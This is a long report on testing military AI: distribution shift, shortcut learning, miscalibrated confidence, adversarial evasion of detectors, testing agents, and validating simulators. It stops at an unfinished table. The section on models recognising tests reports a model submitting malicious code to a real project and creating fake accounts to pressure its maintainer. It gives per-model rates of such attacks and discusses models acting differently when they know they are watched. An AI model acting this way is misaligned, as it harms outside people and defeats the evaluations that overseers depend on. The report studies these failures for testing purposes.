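Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can make a good test result misleading even when the model hasn't changed. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an example described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

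The angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so the test does not show which contributed more to the failure. Simpson's figures were also rough. He was describing a test with a second sensor, although Military Times has since placed the failure "in real conditions". Even so, the case shows that a good score can reveal little about how a system will perform from a new viewpoint.

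Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls learning systems brittle and blames training data with too many images of one type or from one vantage point. A driverless-car company can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers increasingly supplement real images with artificial ones, which introduce their own errors.

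Training on more varied data can make test results carry over much better. In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, with an older image model. Both scored 76 per cent on a standard set of photographs. On household objects photographed at odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72 per cent and the older model 33. A buyer who saw only the standard score would have thought them equally good. But the internet has far more pictures of chairs than of missile launchers seen from above, so CLIP's advantage may be smaller on military targets.

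The Air Force's 25 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to a recogniser on sale in 2026. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes more encouraging tests of AI targeting aids, though the aids still produced some invented output. A small army cannot tell from either result how far its own drone's accuracy will fall in snow, so it needs to test the drone on some pictures taken in snow.

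### Right for the wrong reason

A model can also do well in a test without having learned what its buyers care about. Suppose the supplier photographed tanks on an army range and lorries on roads, and 95 per cent of the tanks but only 5 per cent of the lorries stood on mud. A model that ignored the vehicles and answered "tank" whenever it detected mud would be right 95 per cent of the time. Mud would be a shortcut, like the shade of red that was enough to identify stop signs.

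Testing the model on pictures that the supplier kept out of training would not reveal the shortcut if those pictures came from the same collection, because they would show the same mud. The supplier could honestly advertise 95 per cent accuracy, but the model would do no better than chance at a front where half the tanks and half the lorries stand on mud.

The army can look for shortcuts by erasing the vehicles from a few dozen photographs and checking whether the recogniser still marks a tank. This would expose a reliance on mud in the background, but not on the vehicles' paint or unit badges.

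### Why the confidence figure doesn't help

Simpson was most worried that the Air Force recogniser was right a quarter of the time while its confidence figure was 90 per cent. This figure is a number that the model attaches to its answers, and is unrelated to the statistical confidence level of a test. An operator who trusted the model's figure would have expected about ten mistakes in a hundred answers and got about seventy-five.

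A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. Engineers can check this on stored pictures and adjust the figures, but the adjustment may fail on pictures of a different kind. The reason lies partly in how many recognisers calculate confidence. The model gives each possible label a score, and the software turns the scores into percentages. With three labels and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the confidence in the first label is:

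e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

If "tank", "lorry" and "nothing" score 4, 1 and 1, the confidence in "tank" is 91 per cent. If they score −4, −7 and −7, the confidence is still 91 per cent, because the formula only compares the scores with one another. A combine harvester might fit all three labels badly and still appear on the operator's screen as a tank at 91 per cent.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to an operator, but a human decision is less of a safeguard if the person relies on this figure. It helps if the operator can recognise the target independently, for instance because the picture is clear, but much less if the picture is a grey smudge and the only other information is a wrong percentage.

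### An enemy looks for the gaps

An enemy, unlike bad weather, will try to fool the recogniser. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, published by Task & Purpose in January 2023, retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* that shows how easy this once was. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a detector to warn a squad of approaching people. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot carrying the detector and touch it undetected.

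All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned what a walking person looks like, so it missed Marines who didn't look like that.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and a current detector might well find a man behind a fir tree. But the Marines needed only a day, and no knowledge of the software, to work out their tricks. Scharre's broader point, that an enemy can always adapt, applies to better detectors too.

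Such an enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a hundred hides a tank from the drone's recogniser. In a test with random patterns, the recogniser would miss about 1 per cent of tanks because of camouflage. If the enemy finds such a pattern and paints it on every tank, the recogniser will miss nearly all of them. Since all two hundred drones carry the same model, they will all miss the same tanks.

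### Why fixing one fault can create another

The obvious response to a missed tank is to add pictures of similar tanks to the training data. Suppose a simple recogniser gives 0.8 points for tracks and 0.4 for a boxy outline, and labels an object a tank if it scores at least 1. A tank in the open has both features and scores 1.2. Deep snow hides the tracks, so a tank there scores 0.4 and the recogniser misses it. A bus has a boxy outline but no tracks, so it also scores 0.4, and the recogniser correctly rejects it.

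The supplier now retrains the model on snowy pictures, which raises the value of a boxy outline to 1.1 points. The recogniser finds the tank in the snow, but it also marks every bus as a tank. A programmer could have written a separate rule for snow and left the other rules alone, although such repairs can also go wrong. Training instead changes parameters that affect many kinds of picture. A real model has other features that could separate tanks from buses, but retraining may not preserve the distinction unless the new data includes enough buses.

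Testing version 2 in snow would therefore show whether the repair had worked, but it would miss the damage, which would appear in a summer village, where version 1 had already passed its test.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

AI agents such as the army's planning assistant give testers more to worry about than a recogniser does. Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions in established testing and argue that agents weaken all of them:

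| What established testing assumes | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes new plans, and plans that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to look up while it works |
| The connected tools and databases are known before fielding | The set can grow afterwards |
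| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange instructions and results that no tester specified |
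| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent may act too quickly, or in ways the operator cannot follow |

One of their scenarios shows why classes are hard to define. An agent tracks units across a theatre of war and recommends how to reassign them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed. A tester could easily put both proposals in the class "reassign one unit" and examine only the first.

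Suppose five of the agent's next thousand proposals are as dangerous as the second one. A random sample of thirty would have only about a 14 per cent chance of including any. A list of units and data feeds would not help much, because the danger comes from moving a particular unit at a particular time. Richard and colleagues conclude that someone has to define the limits of the agent's authority. For example, an army could forbid the agent to propose moving a screening unit within six hours of an attack. Testers can check a rule like that in much the same way as the artillery program's 500-metre limit.

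In a naval scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a task group, using radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and reports from allies. It decides where the picture has gaps and which platforms to ask for more information. The agent may consult different sources in calm and rough seas, so testers comparing its performance in the two would struggle to tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused any difference in the results.

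The agent also passes its picture of the situation to the next watch. If it has inferred from a faint contact that a vessel is a fishing boat, the incoming officer may see "fishing boat" with nothing to show that this was a guess. The guess also stays in the agent's memory, where it can influence later guesses. Wiping the memory would prevent this, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted from the agent.

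Testing agents separately can miss problems that appear when the agents work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure does not predict how often a planning system would fail by accident.

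Richard and colleagues identified the eight assumptions by screening 26 public documents, mostly American, British or from NATO, and extracting 240 test practices. They kept an assumption only if a description of a method stated or directly implied it. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, whom they found through personal relationships, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

This is a reasonable way to find out what published methods assume, but classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers may know techniques that aren't in any manual. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They mostly infer from how agents work where test methods would run into trouble, so their paper doesn't show how often an agent in a real headquarters would break each assumption, or how badly. A small army could use the table as a list of questions for the supplier of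 its planning assistant.

### When a model recognises the test

Some language models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. This is a concern for the planning assistant but not for the drone's recogniser, which only labels pictures. The most worrying evidence comes from a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in July 2026. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

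The institute published its investigation in October as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
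| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement from 60 per cent to zero would carry over to real use. This is because the later Anthropic models mentioned much more often in their written reasoning that their conduct might be under test, although Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs.

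The OpenAI models showed the opposite trend, perhaps partly because the newer model was more skilled. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Its zero result may have reflected a lack of ability more than restraint. If so, it was not good evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) raises the possibility that a model may break a rule because its reasoning treats the consequences as unreal. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5's reasoning described a real maintainer as simulated. A planning assistant could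 similarly mistake a real operation for an exercise.

Suppose the army's assistant exceeds its authority in one real task in ten but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only about one test in a hundred would show the fault. Thirty tests would have a 26 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 96 per cent if the assistant recognised none of them. If it recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the fault.

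Some evidence suggests that the effect is usually smaller than this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a gap above 1 per cent in how models complied with requests in only five of the 25 models they examined. It also cites work from 2026 in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The army would still need to find out whether its assistant was one of the exceptions.

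Asking the assistant whether it recognises a test, or searching its output for remarks that suggest it does, would not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined internal signals in six freely available models. Given one test prompt and one real one, a simple statistical classifier using these signals could tell which was which more than 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Beam's developers compare how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that silence does not prove a model is unaware. The army can make tests harder to recognise by using old staff requests, with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, instead of tidy test questions.

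Written questions about the rules are an even weaker test, so an army that wants to know whether its assistant respects the rules of engagement has to watch it plan under them. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July attack in a simulator and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. When they asked the model directly about an attack, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue working with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run. It still attacked in three out of 25 runs after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

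### Soldiers and ordinary software are hard to test too

Armies field soldiers without testing them in every situation they might meet. Ordinary software also fails in ways that its testers did not expect. Patriot's computer followed rules that people had written, yet its clock drifted, and it also classified a British aircraft as a missile. The National Academies point out that users will compare an AI-enabled system with what they had before. If tired soldiers miss a third of camouflaged tanks, a drone that misses a quarter may be an improvement, even if nobody can explain its errors.

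Once engineers had found the error in Patriot's clock, they could calculate how far its search area would shift after any number of hours. But an engineer who finds that the recogniser misses one tank in shadow usually can't calculate which other tanks it will miss, so the army has to go back to testing examples.

People also use knowledge from outside their training. A conscript who has studied tanks only in summer can usually recognise one under snow, and a sentry would probably investigate a cardboard box if he heard laughter coming from it. Soldiers make mistakes too, but two hundred of them are less likely to make the same mistake at once than two hundred copies of one model.

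Human judgement can make up for some of this if the task is narrow enough. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argued that in restricted uses operators still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. That is probably true when a system draws a box around a tank in a clear picture, but less likely when it makes a recommendation based on forty reports the operator has not read.

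The small army can measure part of the difference cheaply by showing ten conscripts and the recogniser the same photographs, half from the summer range and half with snow, smoke or unfamiliar camouflage. If the conscripts' accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent and the recogniser's from 96 to 60, the commander would know not to rely on the summer flights when planning for winter.

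## What can simulation show, and where does it fail?

Thirty live flights cannot cover snow, smoke, dusk and every kind of village, but a computer can run thousands of simulated flights overnight without breaking a drone. How much testers can learn about the real drone from those runs depends on how well the simulator reproduces whatever affects the drone's performance. Engineers use the term "simulation-to-reality gap" for the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the world.

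### From pure software to live exercises

The cheapest simulations use only software. A program draws a landscape with tanks and lorries, and the recogniser, running on an ordinary computer, marks what it detects. If a ten-minute flight runs a hundred times faster than real time, one computer can complete 14,400 flights a day. But the Department of Defense cautions in its autonomy guidebook that some decision software may work properly only in real time, which would limit that computer to 144 flights a day.

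Hardware-in-the-loop tests use the drone's own processor and feed it simulated camera and navigation signals. They happen in real time, so the army can run fewer of them, but they can reveal that the processor overheats or drops every third frame. Testers can also put a real operator in front of the real screen and simulate everything else, to find out how often he notices a wrong box.

In a live exercise with simulated threats, the real drone flies over the range while a computer adds what the army cannot borrow, such as a jammer or a column of enemy vehicles. The Pentagon calls such mixtures live, virtual and constructive testing. ("Virtual" means that real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" means that the people are simulated too.)

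A small army has a simpler option, which *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls log-replay simulation. Testers record sensor data on real trips, then run later versions of the software on the recordings. This works well for the recogniser, because the boxes it draws do not change where the drone flies. It works much less well for software that steers the drone, because a recording does not include what the camera would have filmed after a different turn.

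### Valid for one question, useless for another

A simulator with accurate wind and batteries but crude trees might predict how long the drone can stay in the air, yet be useless for predicting whether it finds a tank in a wood. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to define their questions first, and to compare the simulator's results with data from physical tests. This comparison, called validation, supports only the use the testers had in mind. An official then decides whether to accept the simulator for that use, a decision the department calls accreditation.

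The army could validate its simulator by recording the simulator's prediction for each of ten planned flights before flying them. It should compare the results separately for each condition, because errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone misses 5 per cent of vehicles in the open and 25 per cent under trees, and the true figure is 15 per cent in both. If the test had equal numbers of vehicles in the open and under trees, the predicted and actual averages would match exactly. As with the recogniser's test pictures, the engineers must keep these flights out of the data they use for tuning.

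A few live flights can expose only large errors in a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone misses 4 per cent of vehicles, and the drone misses three in thirty live flights. Even a drone with a true miss rate of 4 per cent would miss three or more about 12 per cent of the time, so the army could neither reject the simulator on this evidence nor say that it had validated it.

### A million runs can give a precise wrong answer

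Any estimate from a simulator contains sampling error, because chance determines which situations come up in the runs. The estimate may also be biased by whatever the simulator gets wrong. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

Suppose the drone really misses 15 per cent of vehicles, but the simulator leaves out dust on the lens, so the simulated drone misses only 5 per cent. For a large number of runs n and a miss rate p, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate. Typical results would be:

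| Evidence | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated flights | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10,000 simulated flights | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 simulated flights | 50,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% |
| 30 live flights | 5 | 5.6% to 34.7% |

Only the interval from the live flights contains the true rate. The million simulated runs would look far more impressive in a briefing, but the commander could not tell from their output that the figure is only a third of the true rate. Likewise, the Osprey's pilots could have flown their simulator for years without discovering the danger of a fast descent.

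### When a system learns the simulator's mistakes

Bias is a greater problem when the system also learned in the simulator. Developers of air-combat software have little choice but to train it there, because data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains. They mostly use reinforcement learning, and the software learns by trial and error in the simulator.

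An interceptor drone that learns to chase other drones in a simulator that doesn't model stalls might learn a turn so tight that a real aircraft would stall and fall. The reward rises even when a turn works only because the simulated physics is wrong, so training tends to select for errors that improve the score. If the testers then use the same simulator, the impossible turn will work again, and they might report a success rate of 99 per cent.

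The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators to separate the tests from the developer's goals, according to its stated rationale. A second simulator would also help catch tactics that exploit the first one's mistake about stalling, unless its engineers had made the same mistake. Developers can reduce the problem during training by randomly varying the simulated physics, so that a tactic that depends on one exact value stops working.

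*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a milder case with a real interceptor. The interceptor's first test flights went badly, and the team could not tell whether the steering or the vision was at fault. They switched to a virtual target and supplied its position directly to the aircraft, and the steering then worked. But each simulated chase had ended when the interceptor reached its target. Real flights continued past that point, and in three of six runs at a stationary target the interceptor manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again.

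Other differences were harder to foresee. The interceptor had trained with 40 to 50 position updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in early flights. Approaches from behind had worked best in simulation, but the direction of approach did not necessarily matter in real flight. The interceptor had learned habits that suited its simulator, without exploiting a flaw in it, and more tests in that simulator would not have revealed the problem.

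In 2023, an Air Force colonel was widely reported to have described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator because he was interfering with its mission. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment". The story may still be a useful warning about badly chosen rewards, but it is not a test result.

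### Years of work for 64 trials

The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland to finish the operational testing of the F-35 fighter. Derek Greer, a Navy simulation official, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* that the threats on the Pentagon's test ranges were too few and too simple to stress the aircraft fully. The simulator runs the jet's own flight software, and pilots fly it against digital enemy aircraft and missiles modelled on classified intelligence. It can stage eight to twelve missions a day, each with eight F-35s against twenty opponents. Flying even one such mission with real aircraft would require a fleet of them and a great deal of fuel.

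DOT&E warned that the simulator would not be ready in 2020, already more than three years after the planned date, and described it as the only adequate place for these tests apart from a real war against a comparable enemy. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) found that the simulator was still delaying the decision on full-rate production, which the Pentagon had originally scheduled for March 2012. Meanwhile, the factories were producing more than 125 aircraft a year. In April 2022 the programme had listed 32 faults to fix before the final trials, and six remained the following February. One of the 32 was a display that lost track of certain surface-to-air missiles.

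The programme finally ran the 64 trials in September 2023. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, they consisted of 11 defensive air battles, 22 missions against cruise missiles and 31 combined attack missions. At eight to twelve missions a day, 64 trials take about a week. By then the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s (Breaking Defense, 2023), so even a terrible result would have come too late to stop their production.

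Officials accredited the simulator "with limitations", and it went into the trials with 65 known deficiencies. DOT&E reviewed the testers' plans to work around them and judged that the trials would be adequate. That judgment is defensible, since a simulator only needs to be right about what affects the result. But DOT&E's report on the results is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the deficiencies mattered. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

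The F-35's software has changed since then, so the simulator needs a new model of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2024 gave fiscal year 2026 as the target for accrediting the updated simulator. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* moved the target to early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The new software first flew in December 2021, so the simulator is about five years behind it. At that pace, a small army could not keep its simulator up to date if its supplier sent a new recogniser every six months.

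The cost is also growing. The Air Force and Navy are spending billions to extend the simulator to other bases, mainly because it has proved excellent for training. Ownership has been another problem. According to Defense Daily, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claimed nine pieces of simulation software as its own private work, and the government accepted a special licence that restricts how it may use, modify or share them. A small army's contract should include the right to run the recogniser in any simulator it chooses.

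### What the X-62A flights added

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that other software can fly it. Under a DARPA programme, several teams put learned air-combat software on board. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how each team had to go through software-only simulation and then hardware-in-the-loop tests before it could fly. The X-62A later fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

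DARPA (2023) quoted an official who said that the team had met no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He said the differences were to be expected but did not describe them. A list of them would be more useful to other testers than the news that the aircraft flew.

The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, because the engineers learned from each flight what to fix before the next. But it means the flights tested different versions of the system, and very few of them may have tested the final one.

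The flights also left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and did not face jamming or uncooperative enemies. The flights are good evidence that learned software can safely control a fast jet near another one, but they provide hardly any about whether it could find a hidden enemy.

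### Real missiles and digital targets

In 2026 the US Air Force fired missiles from two uncrewed fighters that it wants to fly alongside crewed ones. The YFQ-44A fired first, in July, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *USAF's Autonomous AI fighter drone just fired a 'real' AMRAAM air-to-air missile* that the missile was real. On 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had launched the same type of missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target". Greenbaum (2026) reported in *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* that both aircraft passed.

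The YFQ-42A's test was a live exercise with a simulated threat. The real launch could show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the command to fire gets through. But because the target existed only as data, the test could not show whether the aircraft's sensors would have found a real one, or whether the missile would have hit it. One success is also very little evidence of reliability. By the zero-failure rule, it shows at 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 95 per cent.

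More of the practice now takes place in simulators. The U.S. Navy's *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots worked with the Navy's own planned uncrewed fighter inside the Patuxent River simulator. The simulator should be good for finding out whether pilots can manage such an aircraft in a crowded battle. It is less useful for learning how the aircraft behaves, because the Navy is still developing it and has few flights to validate the model against.

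### How paired trials stretch a budget

An army can use a biased simulator safely if it measures the bias. It can do this by repeating each live flight trial in the simulator with the same vehicle, ground, height and light.

Suppose the drone finds 27 of 30 vehicles in live flights, or 90 per cent. In simulated copies of those flights it finds 28, or 93 per cent. In 10,000 other simulated flights, drawn from the full range of conditions in which the army expects to use it, the drone finds 85 per cent. The simulator overstated the drone's success rate by about 3 percentage points on the thirty flights, so the army subtracts 3 from 85 and estimates that the drone finds about 82 per cent. The live result was too high because the thirty situations happened to be easier than usual, which the army could not have known from the live flights alone.

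To work out what this is worth, call the live result of a flight L and the simulated result S. The army makes n paired flights and a very large number of extra simulated ones. Its estimate is:

(average of L − bS over the pairs) + b × (average of S over the extra runs)

In the example, b was 1. The simulator's average error cancels out for any b, because S is subtracted in one half and added back in the other. With enough extra runs, the second half has almost no sampling error. The variance of the estimate, which measures its sampling error, is then:

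[Var(L) − 2b Cov(L, S) + b² Var(S)] / n

This is smallest when b = Cov(L, S)/Var(S). Substituting that value gives:

Var(L) × (1 − r²) / n

Here r is the correlation between live and simulated results. It is 1 if the simulator's results rise and fall exactly in step with the live ones, and 0 if they are unrelated. An army that flew N live trials without a simulator would have a variance of Var(L)/N. Setting the two equal gives N = n/(1 − r²), so thirty paired flights are worth the following:

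| Correlation r | Live flights that thirty pairs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 158 |

A mediocre simulator therefore gains the army almost nothing, while a very good one makes its test flights five times as informative. Adding many more simulator runs helps only modestly. Luo and colleagues give a version of the formula for a limited number of extra runs. At a correlation of 0.9, 300 extra runs make thirty pairs as informative as 114 flights, and 3,000 make them as informative as about 150.

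The army also has to estimate r from the same thirty pairs. If it measures 0.7, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.45 and 0.85, so the thirty flights could be worth anywhere from 38 to 106 flights. The situations in the pairs must be a random sample of those in which the drone will work. If the officers choose thirty easy ones, they measure the simulator's error only where it is probably smallest.

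### What the method saved in practice

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried a similar method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They ran 60 paired trials in each experiment and added hundreds of simulated ones with other objects. They then worked out how many real trials alone would have given an equally narrow interval:

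| Software and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The robot trials achieved about half the saving that the formula predicts, which is r², or 52 per cent, at a correlation of 0.72. Part of the reason is that Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are guaranteed to hold even with few trials, and this guarantee makes the intervals somewhat wider. They also fixed b at 1.

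The guarantee is worth having. Luo and colleagues report that their method needed markedly fewer real samples in tests with driverless cars and a four-legged robot, but it relies on an estimate of the variance, which can be wrong when there are few trials. Badithela and colleagues tested intervals of this type and found that they could contain the true value less often than they should, and that adding simulated runs could make this worse. An army with thirty flights should treat the 59 in the table as optimistic and plan for something nearer 40.

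The row with no saving covers the three easier positions, where the robot succeeded with most objects and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. An army would likewise get no saving from simulation when testing a drone that nearly always finds its target.

Some of their techniques for raising the correlation would take few resources to copy. They gave partial credit, such as half a point if the robot grasped an object but didn't deliver it, instead of recording only success or failure. The army could similarly record the distance at which the recogniser first marks each tank. The researchers also ran each simulated trial from 20 slightly different starting points and averaged the results, so that one lucky run would not distort the comparison.

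### Why pairing doesn't help with rare failures

Pairing makes an average more precise, but it does not make the thirty flights more likely to include a rare event. If a fault appears on one flight in a thousand, thirty flights have a 3 per cent chance of revealing it, even if pairing makes their average as precise as one from 158 flights.

The simulator may sometimes produce the fault, but the army cannot check whether it does so at the right rate. That would take pairs in which the real drone failed, and there probably won't be any. If all thirty live flights succeed, the live results do not vary, so the army cannot calculate a correlation. The simulator might show the drone attacking its own side once in 10,000 runs when the true rate is once in 500, and thirty pairs without a failure would look much the same as if the rates matched. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers only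 one part of validation, and that extreme results and known types of failure need separate work.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of sampling at random. If ten conditions, such as sun angle, dust and the distance between vehicles, each have ten settings, there are ten billion combinations, and a million random runs would try one in ten thousand of them. A search program uses each result to choose the next run. If the recogniser's score for a tank drops when the sun gets lower, the program lowers the sun further and then adds dust.

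Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed in the 2010s for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses a program to search a simulator for likely failures. The program controls the simulated disturbances, gaining points for causing a failure and losing points for using unlikely disturbances. Suppose a drone loses track of a tank after a freak gust that occurs on one flight in a thousand. It also loses track when the sun is low, the lens is dusty and the tank is half hidden, all at once. If each of these three conditions occurs on one flight in five and they are independent, they coincide on one flight in 125, so the search would favour this second route to failure. Testers could otherwise spend weeks on failures that occur only in extreme weather.

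The army can then recreate the failure on the range. If the real drone also fails, the army has found a genuine fault with only a flight or two. If it doesn't, the army may have found an error in the simulator, which is also useful. The army cannot use the number of simulated failures to calculate a failure rate, because the program was designed to search for them.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The program may have stopped too early or got stuck testing similar cases. It can also vary only what the programmers included in the simulation and made adjustable. If the simulated lens never gets dusty, no search will find the failure that dust causes. Similarly, a search of simulated Marines walking towards DARPA's detector might never have tested one hiding in a cardboard box.

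## Which tests should a small budget buy first?

A night of simulated flights costs little more than the electricity, while each live flight uses up one of the thirty the army can afford. Cheap tests should therefore come first and help decide where to send the live flights. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook explains that a test can cover a huge number of situations only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and cover very few. It recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on one component, such as the target detector and its camera, and then moving on to a few realistic trials of the whole system.

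### From the desk to the range

Narrowing the claim is free, and every condition that the army gives up leaves more flights for the others.

A hazard analysis on paper takes a few days of people's time. In a method called STPA, officers and engineers go through each command that the crew or the software can give and ask what would happen if it came too early or too late, lasted too long, or never came. The Department of Defense describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the compulsory safety checks but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, some of them in the handover between human and software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The results depend heavily on who takes part. For the army's drone, a day of this analysis might reveal that nobody knows what the operator sees if the video freezes with a box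 still on the screen.

Tests on recorded data come next, preferably before the army signs a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon make suppliers take standard tests before it awards a contract. A small army with three bids could run all three recognisers on the same 2,000 photographs over a weekend and use its test flights for the best one or two. If a conscript needs a minute to label each photograph, labelling the whole set takes about 33 hours.

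The army can then attack the model with the same photographs. A script can mirror, darken or blur each one, or paste netting over the vehicle, and count how often the model's answer changes. Nobody has to label the new pictures, because the edits don't change which vehicle they show. After that, conscripts can try to fool the real camera with branches, paint and plywood. The camera doesn't have to be on the drone. The guidebook suggests testing autonomy software on cheap substitute aircraft, including foam hobby planes. For a recogniser, mounting the camera on a fire engine's ladder might be enough.

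The army should use live flights mainly where cheaper tests give conflicting results or cannot reproduce the conditions. Suppose the recogniser finds 97 per cent of tanks in the open in photographs and 96 per cent in the simulator. Two or three flights over open ground are then enough to check for a gross error. If it finds 90 per cent of tanks under trees in photographs but only 65 per cent in the simulator, the army should fly many more trials over tanks under trees. According to the guidebook, trials provide little useful evidence when the testers already know that the AI will fail or easily succeed. Vibration, real jamming and nervous operators also need live flights, because neither photographs nor simulated trials can fully reproduce them. The army should still choose some flights at random, because its cheap tests may all have missed the same problem.

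### How eight flights can cover four conditions

In a designed experiment, testers change several conditions at once, following a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Starting from an easy flight and changing one condition at a time uses flights less efficiently and misses problems that appear only when conditions combine, such as when a tank is under trees and the sun is low.

Four conditions with two settings each have 16 combinations. The following plan uses eight of them:

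| Flight | Sun | Cover | Height | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
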